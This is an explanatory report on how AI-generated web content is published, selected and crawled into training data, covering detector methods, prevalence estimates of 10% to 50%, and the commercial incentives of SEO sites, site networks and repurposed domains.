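# Who publishes AI-generated content online and how their incentives shape future models

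## How published AI output becomes training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people and firms have been adding text written by language models to the web, so newer models now train partly on the output of older ones. Newer image models also train partly on the output of older ones, because developers train them on pictures and captions from web pages.

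Only a fraction of what models produce becomes training data. Someone first has to put it on a public page, and people do so to rank higher in search results, earn advertising income, make sales, gain political influence, or sometimes just because they like it. Here, a publisher is any person, firm or automated account that puts AI output on the public internet. Publishers' choices affect the next model because the output they leave out never enters the public text it trains on.

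### From prompt to training run

The process starts when a user types a request, or prompt, into a chatbot. Usually the answer goes no further, because the user has learned what they wanted to know or dislikes the draft and asks for another. Some answers go into an email or a school essay, and a few are published as a blog post, a review or a company web page. AI-generated text is text that a model wrote with little human input, and AI-edited text is human writing that a model has substantially revised.

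A crawler, a program that follows links across the web, then saves a copy of each page it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has collected these copies since 2008 and adds a snapshot about once a month. It announced a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages for August 2026. The archive holds only pages that anyone can open. Sites with a paywall or a login are probably scarcer in it than on the web as a whole, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a study that used the archive. Private chats and internal company documents do not enter by this route unless somebody posts them.

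A raw crawl is full of menus, duplicates and junk, so developers clean it before use. The remaining text, often combined with books, code and other sources, becomes the pretraining corpus, which a model learns from during pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Quality filters, which are rules or small classifiers that keep or discard each page, do much of the cleaning. Cleaning removes a large share of the text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens of crawled text (a token is a word or part of one) and had 200 billion left after rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates.

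A large amount of AI text survives this filtering. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI ideas in long-form writing, used a sample from FineWeb, a filtered corpus made entirely from Common Crawl. Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether text is AI-generated, labelled 56% of the 842,301 documents in the study's training set as wholly AI-written, including news articles, personal blogs and user reviews. The study kept only long English documents that were labelled entirely human or entirely AI, so the 56% figure can't be applied to FineWeb as a whole. Even so, about 470,000 documents labelled as AI-written had passed FineWeb's filters.

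Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, a much shorter stage in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. They usually then reward answers that human raters, or other models, judge better. These later stages can suppress habits from pretraining or add new ones, which makes it hard to trace a finished chatbot's traits to particular web pages.

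### Why training makes similar text more likely

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

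Suppose the words "this mug is" occur ten times in a corpus, six times before "gorgeous" and four times before "sturdy". If the model gives "gorgeous" probability q and "sturdy" probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its corpus. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the mug is gorgeous or whether a person or a program wrote the sentence.

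The effect also spreads beyond exact repetition. A model uses the same parameters in many contexts, so an adjustment that favours "gorgeous" after "this mug is" will tend to favour it after "this vase is" as well. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) explains some verbal habits of chatbots in this way. When a kind of writing is overrepresented in training, models can end up using its mannerisms more than people typically do. The paper's example is the em dash, which is common in journalism and academic prose. Instruction tuning may well contribute to such habits too, so this explanation is plausible but not established for any particular habit.

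### What people ask for and what appears in public

The best evidence on private use comes from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software instead of human readers to classify a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about a tenth of messages, as did requests to edit or criticise text the user supplied.

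The same study sorted messages by intent. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking" (the user wants information or advice), 40% were "doing" (the user wants something produced, such as a draft, a plan or code) and 11% were "expressing" (reflection and play). Most publishable text comes from the "doing" group, though much of that group must be emails and coursework. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), asking is still the largest category outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely to want something produced.

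Surveys also suggest that little chatbot output is meant for an audience. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. The accompanying Pew Research Center chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 42% of adults use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work.

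Public web pages contain a different mix of text from chatbot conversations. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 formats, including product pages, news articles, listicles, tutorials, user reviews, personal blogs and organisations' "about" pages. Their closest format to a chatbot conversation is the question-and-answer forum, where people write knowing that strangers will read their posts. A clinic's article on rashes fits naturally on the public web, but a worried person's question about a rash, with six follow-up questions, does not.

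Websites dominated by AI-generated text are usually commercial. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) compared about 10,000 websites whose prose is mostly machine-written with a larger group of other sites. In its sample from Common Crawl, 79.6% of the AI-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, against 59.9% of the others. Many of the AI-dominated sites belonged to software firms or to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and few were personal sites. However, the gap disappeared among sites found through "how-to" searches on Bing, so it depends partly on which part of the web is sampled.

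Comparing ChatGPT's traffic with the size of a web crawl gives a rough idea of how much AI output stays private. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of the 2025 study, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot has fewer pages than that, so even if AI had written every page in it, there would be fewer pages than ChatGPT replies in one day. The comparison is rough because replies are often shorter than web pages and the snapshot misses much of the web.

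These usage figures describe ordinary users well but provide much less information about the heaviest publishers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the current version of the statistics, covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes enterprise use and the coding tool Codex. A firm that generates thousands of pages through its own software would probably not appear in the data.

### The shop owner's ten drafts

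The owner of a small online shop might ask a chatbot for ten descriptions of a mug and post only the most enthusiastic one. This is part of selection, the process by which some outputs are published on the web, collected by crawlers and included in a training corpus, while others are not.

Suppose one in ten of the model's descriptions is gushing, and the drafts are independent of each other. The chance that a batch of ten contains at least one gushing draft is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If every shop owner generates ten drafts and publishes a gushing one whenever the batch contains one, gushing descriptions are 10% of what the model writes but about 65% of what the public sees. They are overrepresented by a factor of about 6.5, which is their selection weight.

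A new model that learned product descriptions only from these posts would gush about 65% of the time, even before anyone chose among its drafts. Mixing in other descriptions weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If four-fifths of the descriptions in the corpus came from people who gush one time in ten, the new model would gush about 21% of the time, still double the original rate. The owners can then choose again, from drafts that already gush more often.

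People have always thrown away drafts, but AI has made drafts much cheaper. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a report on cheap, mass-produced AI content (commonly called "slop", though the term is disputed), puts the cost of making content at close to zero. If one draft in ten gushes, an owner who can afford three drafts from a copywriter has a 27% chance of getting at least one gushing draft. With ten free drafts the chance rises to 65%, and with fifty it is nearly 100%. Low cost can also lead publishers to skip selection. A publisher who posts thousands of pages without reading them doesn't choose among drafts, so the posted text gushes as often as the model's output ordinarily does.

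That publisher still makes a coarser selection by generating product pages and not algebra lessons. Choosing what to generate should affect future models differently from choosing which outputs to publish, because a language model learns which text follows which context. Publishing many product pages won't necessarily change how a model answers a question about algebra, although some spillover is possible. Choosing the warmest of ten product descriptions changes what the model writes when asked for one.

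Dolezal and colleagues studied newly published websites up to mid-2025 and found evidence that as AI text increased, sentiment became more positive and meaning less varied, according to their summary, reproduced in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). The more positive sentiment could come from shop owners picking the most enthusiastic draft, or from shop owners posting the first draft they get from a chatbot that is cheerful by default. Telling the two apart would require the discarded drafts, or a random sample of the same model's answers to the same prompts, and web pages include neither.

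If millions of publishers choose as in the simplified mug example, each for their own reasons, what does the next model learn to assign a higher probability to?

The evidence is strong on how much AI-generated content is online but partial on who publishes it and why. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for detectors' false alarms and misses. They estimated that nearly a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. He and Govindan inferred incentives from advertisements, affiliate links and a language model's reading of each site, without asking the owners. Weedon and colleagues drew on a workshop and on investigators' reports, which reveal motives well but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

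There is little evidence on how published AI text affects large models. Visokay and colleagues write that one could "reasonably expect" future models to write less like people and more like their predecessors, but their study measured web pages and did not train any models. A direct test would have to compare models that differ only in the published AI text they trained on, and training each one at full scale is very expensive.

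## How much of the web is AI-generated, and how that text differs

The influence of published AI output on the next model depends partly on how much of it there is and how it differs from human writing. Recent estimates run from 10% of English-language web pages to 50% of new online articles. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things. The software used to recognise AI text also makes mistakes, which only some studies correct for. Below, "AI text" means text that AI generated or edited.

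### How detectors work

Few web pages have a label showing whether a person or a model wrote them, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate this from the wording. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is to two closely related language models. It starts with the penalty that models are trained to minimise, averaged over the text's tokens. The exponential of this average is called perplexity. Chatbots favour likely words, so their writing tends to have a low average penalty.

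The penalty also depends on subject matter, since a passage about an obscure medieval tax is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore divides the average penalty by a second figure, the penalty that one of its two models would receive if the other chose each next token. A text with an average penalty of 2.4 and a second figure of 3.0 scores 0.8. Lower scores suggest AI, and He and Govindan used a cut-off of 0.902 to classify single pages.

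Pangram is a trained classifier. Its developer made the open version by further training a small language model on labelled examples to sort texts into human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated. The accuracy of such a classifier depends on its training examples. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors and found that Pangram's third version made no errors on texts of more than 50 words from the main chatbots of the time, but it did not detect text from two older OpenAI models built only to continue a passage.

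Visokay and colleagues tested two AI-text detectors, Binoculars and the open version of Pangram, on texts of known origin. On a benchmark of fully AI-generated English, each detected about 72%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. The choice of detector therefore strongly affects how many AI-edited pages researchers find.

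Both detectors also raise false alarms, which researchers can measure on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a capable language model. On English-only pages from that period, the false-alarm rate was 4.5% for Pangram and 3.0% for Binoculars. On pages that mix English with another language, Pangram's rate was 28.5%. Its false alarms clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them. Binoculars can mistake famous texts for machine writing. He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, labelled a website hosting the Bible as machine-written, probably because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict it easily.

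### Correcting for false alarms and misses

The share of pages that a detector flags is its raw flag rate, p. Suppose the true share of AI pages is θ, the detector flags a fraction s of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of human pages. The flags then come from two groups:

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 English pages, and that it catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. This implies about 230 AI pages, of which the detector catches about 165, and 770 human pages, of which it wrongly flags about 35.

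The correction raises the estimate in this example because the misses outnumber the false alarms. When AI text is rare, the correction lowers the estimate. If the same detector flagged 50 of 1,000 pages, the corrected share would be under 1%, because human pages alone would produce about 45 flags. The error rates also have to fit the kind of pages being checked. With the 28.5% false-alarm rate for bilingual pages, 200 flags in 1,000 would give an impossible negative share.

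Visokay and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated false-alarm rates from 30 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021, allowing the rates to vary with a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's link network. They estimated miss rates from labelled AI text. They then combined both detectors' results in a single statistical model, so that the final estimate reflected the uncertainty about the detectors' error rates.

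### Where AI text is most common

The 5.1 million pages came from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of such pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year.

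| Group of pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| On the most central websites | 11.6% |
| On the least central websites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Centrality here means PageRank, a score that rises as more websites link to a site, with links from well-connected sites raising it more. The most central group has only about 900 domains, among them WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The least central group includes a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. The two least central of the six groups hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

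These differences mostly remain after adjusting for other ways the groups differ. For example, .gov pages differ from .com pages in language, length and centrality. When both groups have the same mix of all three, the gap between them shrinks from 23.6 to 18.9 points.

An estimated 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15.2% of pages under 150 words. Long pages also count for more in training, because language models learn from tokens, and the AI share of all the words in a crawl is probably higher than the AI share of its pages. The true gap between long and short pages may be smaller, because the estimates are based on the assumption that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, and they usually miss more of it on short pages.

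The narrow interval around 23.6% depends on Visokay and colleagues' assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Researchers lack web pages from after 2021 that are almost certainly human-written, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false alarms. Other versions of the model with the same assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Holding the error rates fixed throughout gave 27.7% and fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, letting the false-alarm rate drift continuously gave estimates from 9% to 22%, because a changing false-alarm rate could account for much of the recent rise in flagged pages.

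The estimate also rests mainly on one detector, Pangram. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged, so it added little independent confirmation. The figure for pages without English is even less reliable, because only Pangram scored those pages and it detected just 36% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark. The gap between English and other languages appeared in every version of the model, but its size varied.

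### Why other studies report 10%, 35% or 50%

Bestvater and colleagues also ran the open version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, but many of those pages date from before ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%.

Only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure applies to dated pages and might not hold for the rest. The figure also covers more than three and a half years of pages, including the early months when AI text was still scarce, so the share among the newest dated pages is probably higher.

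Even for pages of all ages, 10% looks low beside the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. Most of the gap comes from which pages are counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, such as login screens and menus, which removed about 42% of the archive. They calculate that if they included all English pages, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of them.

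Different detection thresholds probably explain much of the remaining difference. Pangram flagged about 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages at Bestvater and colleagues' threshold, compared with 4.5% of English-only ones at Visokay and colleagues' threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for either error. If their detector caught 72% of AI pages, as in the example above, correcting for both errors would raise their estimate from 10% to about 13%, so the lack of correction explains only a small part of the difference.

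Dolezal and colleagues measured only new websites. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each English page. They then ran the Pangram detector on the page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches Bestvater and colleagues' figure for dated pages, but partly by coincidence, since their figure covers several years of pages still online in 2026.

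The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its May 2026 update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words, a publication date and code marking it as an article. The share of primarily AI-generated articles, averaged over three commercial detectors, was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

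Correcting for detector errors barely changes that figure. The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average they missed under 2% of articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. However, Graphite did not test them on articles that a model drafted and a person then edited. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), many articles mix human and AI writing, and Graphite counts an article as AI when detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or AI assistance.

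He and Govindan used a stricter definition. Their system, DeGenTWeb, identifies whole websites whose prose is mostly AI-generated, and is meant to exclude sites where a model merely polished human writing. It removes text that repeats across a site, runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages, and passes the spread of scores to a simple classifier. They trained and tested the classifier on websites from 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a model had replaced the main text.

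Checking several pages per site makes the result much more reliable. With one page per site, the system missed about 15% of the AI-dominated test sites. With 15 pages it missed 1.5%, and it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human sites. A low false-alarm rate matters when AI sites are uncommon. If 5% of websites were AI-dominated, a detector that caught all of them but had a 1% false-alarm rate would still be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged.

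DeGenTWeb labelled 7.3% of 117,069 Common Crawl websites as AI-dominated. Among sites whose earliest sampled copy dated from 2026, the share was 20.9%. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% shifted clearly towards machine-like scores, about fourteen times as many as with randomly shuffled dates.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with AI text, August 2026 (corrected) | 24% |
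| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age with AI text, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites with AI text, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites new in 2026 whose prose is mostly AI-generated | 21% |

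The studies seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has hardly changed since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages is growing faster than before. A steady 50% AI share of new articles would still raise the share of all pages as new pages join or replace old ones, which explains part of the difference but not the acceleration. Growth may have moved to pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and company pages, but neither study tested this.

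The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on Pangram. Visokay and colleagues, Bestvater and colleagues, and Dolezal and colleagues all relied mainly on a version of it, and Graphite used it as one of three detectors. If Pangram consistently misjudges some kinds of text, these estimates largely share the error. The main exception is the study by He and Govindan, which also found a steep rise after ChatGPT's release. None of the estimates covers social media well, because crawlers can't reach many platforms and detectors are unreliable on short posts.

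### Tone, variety and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues used their monthly samples to test whether the web's content had changed as AI text spread. To measure how varied the texts were, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed how similar pairs of texts were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Texts were more similar to each other in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). Pairs of AI texts had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other texts.

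The change in tone was larger. Months with more AI text also had more positive writing (a correlation of 0.56), and AI texts had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. The scores came from a classifier that was trained on tweets and applied only to the first 500 characters of each text.

Neither result shows that AI made pages of the same kind more positive or more similar in meaning. Many things changed on the web between 2022 and 2025, and any steady trend would correlate with the spread of AI text. Comparing AI texts with others avoids that problem, but AI-dominated websites are more often commercial, and commercial pages tend to be upbeat whoever writes them. Whatever the cause, a model that trains on these pages is still trained on text that is more positive and more similar in meaning.

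The study found no significant decline in accuracy. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer false claims, but the difference could easily be chance (correlation = −0.19, p = 0.27).

Writing style did not become significantly more uniform either, although 83% of the US adults who answered a survey question for the study leaned towards believing it had. The correlation was 0.24 (p = 0.17). With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The measure was also crude because it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text, which reflects topic and spelling as well as style.

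Particular habits of phrasing have clearly spread. Bestvater and colleagues counted several of them in pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" constructions | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Most of the growth in typical AI words came during 2023, while em dashes began their sustained rise only after mid-2024. Newer chatbots may write differently from older ones, or people may have started using them for different kinds of writing. The word list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", so a high count is weak evidence that any single page is AI-generated.

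These counts are consistent with the lack of a significant change in overall style. Em dashes doubled in frequency but still appear only about once in 900 words, which would hardly affect a comparison of three-character sequences.

### Newer models are harder to detect

When He and Govindan developed DeGenTWeb in mid-2025, it recognised as AI-generated nearly all the test sites they had made with the website-building company Wix's AI tool. Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb recognised none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan made with the new version. The median Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, well inside the range for human-written text.

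To test whether newer language models could cause such a failure, the authors generated seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. For MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, its miss rates were between 0% and 29%.

Binoculars relies on AI text being unusually predictable to its own two models, which are much smaller and older than these systems. The high scores show that the newest models' writing is no longer unusually predictable to those two models. Switching to another free detector helped only partly, because the best alternative still missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites.

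Pangram's commercial detector did far better. DeGenTWeb identified all the new Wix sites with it, and the detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test that mixed new Wix blog posts with pages from 2014. But checking 100,000 websites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars, so He and Govindan kept Binoculars and treat their prevalence figures as lower bounds.

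Missed text can also distort the trend. In DeGenTWeb's results, the share of AI-dominated sites peaked at 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025 and then dipped. DeGenTWeb suggests that publishers may have started using models that Binoculars can't recognise. If so, the detector caused the apparent decline, and AI-dominated sites may have kept spreading. Visokay and colleagues' estimate faces a milder version of the same risk, because they measured Pangram's misses on labelled texts from models released in 2025 or earlier.

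## Businesses and search-driven websites

Most AI-dominated websites can make money from visitors, and search engines are one of the main ways to attract them. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means writing and arranging pages so that they rank higher in search results. It was an established trade long before ChatGPT, but writing was one of its main costs, and language models have nearly removed that cost.

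### How a page earns money from search

The owner of a cooking site might pick a phrase that people type into search engines, such as "how long do boiled eggs keep", and publish a page about it. If the page ranks near the top of the results, some searchers click on it, and advertising networks pay the owner for the ads shown to those visitors. If the page links to an egg cooker in an online shop and a visitor buys one, the shop may pay the owner a share of the price, called an affiliate commission. A plumber or clinic with a website earns nothing from the visit itself but hopes the visitor will book an appointment.

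Owners can also sell links. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a sign that the second site is worth showing, so some businesses pay other sites to link to them, and a page made to carry these links can serve its purpose without any readers.

Whether a page is worth publishing depends heavily on its cost. Ahrefs' *The State of AI in Content Marketing* (2025) puts the average cost of a blog post at $611 for marketers who don't use AI and $131 for those who do. Ahrefs, which sells SEO and AI writing tools, calculated both averages from broad price brackets, so they are rough.

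Full automation is far cheaper. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, a network of more than 200 advertising sites whose operators accidentally left their prompts and settings exposed in the sites' code. A 56-slide article cost the operators less than $2.25. The researchers work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers protection against such sites.

The table below compares these costs with two assumed levels of income. In the first, ads earn one cent per visit. In the second, one in 500 visitors to a plumber's site becomes a customer worth $200 in profit, which averages 40 cents per visit.

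| Cost of the page | Visits to break even on ads | Visits to break even on new customers |
|---|---|---|
| $611 (written without AI) | 61,100 | about 1,530 |
| $131 (written with AI) | 13,100 | about 330 |
| $2.25 (automated slideshow) | 225 | 6 |

On these assumptions, an advertising site that pays $611 per article has to stick to popular subjects, while one that pays $2.25 can profit from a subject that only a few hundred people will ever look up. The plumber could perhaps afford a human writer for a few pages, but with AI the same budget buys pages for every suburb and every kind of blocked drain.

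Low costs also affect whether publishers check pages before posting them. Suppose a publisher generates 10,000 pages at ten cents each, and one in a hundred earns $50 while the rest earn nothing. The pages cost $1,000 and bring in $5,000. Paying an editor $2 to check each one would cost another $20,000, more than the pages earn. The publisher could instead wait to see which hundred pages attract visitors and check only those, for $200. The other 9,900 would stay online unchecked, and a crawler could still copy them.

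### Who runs AI-dominated websites

He and Govindan inferred owners' motives from their websites. They compared 10,070 AI-dominated sites, which they had found through Common Crawl and Bing and could still load, with 13,851 other sites. On up to three pages per site, they looked for ads, affiliate links and signs of the software behind the site. They also had a language model categorize each site, for example as an online shop or personal site, based on up to five sample pages. They counted a site as having a "clear financial incentive" if its category was commercial or it carried ads or affiliate links.

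In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominated sites met this test, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Meeting the test shows that a site's owner can profit from visitors, but not that the owner used AI for that reason.

He and Govindan's counts for the Common Crawl and Bing samples together give these shares:

| Type of site | AI-dominated sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service businesses | 35.5% | 29.0% |
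| Editorial sites, such as blogs and guides | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shops | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate sites | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Online software | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal and organisational sites | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Service businesses are the largest group, and many of their sites have an appointment form. Businesses with web addresses ending in .ae (the United Arab Emirates), .pk (Pakistan) or .ph (the Philippines) are also common.

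The biggest difference between the columns is that the AI-dominated group has almost no personal or organisational sites. If those sites are excluded from both groups, service businesses make up about 36% of each, and the shares of shops, affiliate sites, editorial sites and software firms each differ by less than three percentage points. The AI-dominated web therefore looks much like the rest of the commercial web. He and Govindan suggest that people and organisations may avoid AI text to protect their reputations, or because they have little to gain from it.

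AI-dominated sites are more likely than other sites to use entry-level advertising networks. Google's AdSense appeared on 16.9% of AI-dominated sites and 12.1% of others. Four services that are more advanced, including Raptive and Mediavine, appeared on 3.7% of AI-dominated sites and 6.3% of others.

Few AI-dominated sites try to build a returning audience. About 3.1% had a subscription or donation link, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used newsletter or membership tools such as Mailchimp or Substack, compared with 7.1%. Both gaps appeared in every category of site. He and Govindan conclude that these sites tend to make their money from one-off visits, so their owners lose little if a reader leaves disappointed.

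Some sites have no visible income. The study found no ads or affiliate links on about half of the AI-dominated editorial sites. These 1,506 sites make up 15% of all AI-dominated sites, and their subjects include bird care, crystals and board-game rules. He and Govindan think many are hobbies, new projects or abandoned sites. Others may earn money in ways the study couldn't detect, such as ads that load only after a visitor accepts cookies. One of the sites, a photography guide, seems to be a demonstration site for a company that sells website themes.

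### Networks of sites with one owner

Advertising accounts show that some people own many sites. AdSense gives each account an ID, and sites with the same ID pay their advertising revenue to the same recipient. Among AI-dominated sites with an ID, 17.3% shared it with another site in the study, about twice the 8.8% among other sites. The true shares are probably higher, because a random sample of the web will usually miss most of an owner's other sites. Some groups of sites with the same ID included sites that were not AI-dominated, so an owner may use AI on only some of their sites.

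The largest group had 18 AI-dominated sites on subjects such as recipes, home and lifestyle. Each site covered one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and attributed every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and over 290,000 in total. One owner's choice of prompts and topics therefore affected as many pages as the choices of thousands of ordinary bloggers.

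Shared software can also suggest a common owner, although many unrelated sites use the same tools. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites that ran the same distinctive code. None carried ads or affiliate links, but all linked to websites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search rankings. He and Govindan also list one of the 32, a site about gemstones, as an example of a site without a visible source of income. Some of the apparent hobby sites may therefore be businesses whose customers are other websites.

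### Old domains with new text

Many AI-dominated sites have addresses that are older than ChatGPT. Of the 2,470 that He and Govindan found through Bing, 1,669 had at least one page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these older addresses had previously been unused or inactive. 19.5% had fewer than five early pages in the archive and appeared unused, and another 13.7% had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. For other sites, the figures were 1.6% and 4.2%.

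CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Buyers want previously owned addresses like this one because they come with existing visitors and a history, according to a DoubleVerify director quoted in Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). Many AutoBait sites used addresses that their previous owners had let lapse, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

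Some buyers do this on a large scale. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, the WIRED reporter found that one entrepreneur in Serbia operated over 2,000 such sites, including the former addresses of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website.

Most of the other two-thirds of the older addresses seem to have stayed active and switched to AI text. Among 883 with enough archived pages to compare, the Binoculars detector flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT's release and 65.3% of later ones as AI-generated. After ChatGPT's release, every car-maintenance guide on one site began with a stray formatting marker that chatbots put around code, so the publisher probably pasted in the output without looking at it.

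Sites that switched to AI-generated content also started publishing faster. Among sites with a steady record from 2020 to 2022, the median AI-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before. For other sites, the ratio was 0.7. These figures depend on how often the archive visits each site, so they measure publishing only indirectly.

### What marketers say about their use of AI

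Surveys suggest that most marketers use AI but check the output. Ahrefs surveyed 879 people between December 2024 and February 2025, and 87% used AI to help create content. Only 4% said more than three-quarters of what they published was AI text with no editing or added input, while half said none of it was. Among AI users, 80% checked the text by hand and 3% didn't check it at all. Only 16% told visitors they used AI. Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

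Drafting with AI may have become less common. Siege Media, a content marketing agency, found that 97% of content marketers planned to use AI in 2026, but that the share using it to write drafts fell from 57% in 2025 to 44% in 2026.

Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* (2026), a web design agency's survey of 1,042 content marketers, found that they spend 50 minutes less on each post than in 2022. Over the same period, the share who reported "strong results" fell from 26% to 14%. None of the uses of AI in the survey correlated with better results. The decline in reported results could have many causes, including competition from other marketers who are also producing posts faster.

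The web can be full of unedited AI text even if most marketers edit carefully, because these surveys count each marketer once, while a crawler counts every page they publish. The median AI user in Ahrefs' survey published 17 articles a month, but the highest reported figure was 10,000, as many as 588 median users would publish. The surveys also miss most operators of sites like AutoBait, who have little reason to answer questions about their methods.

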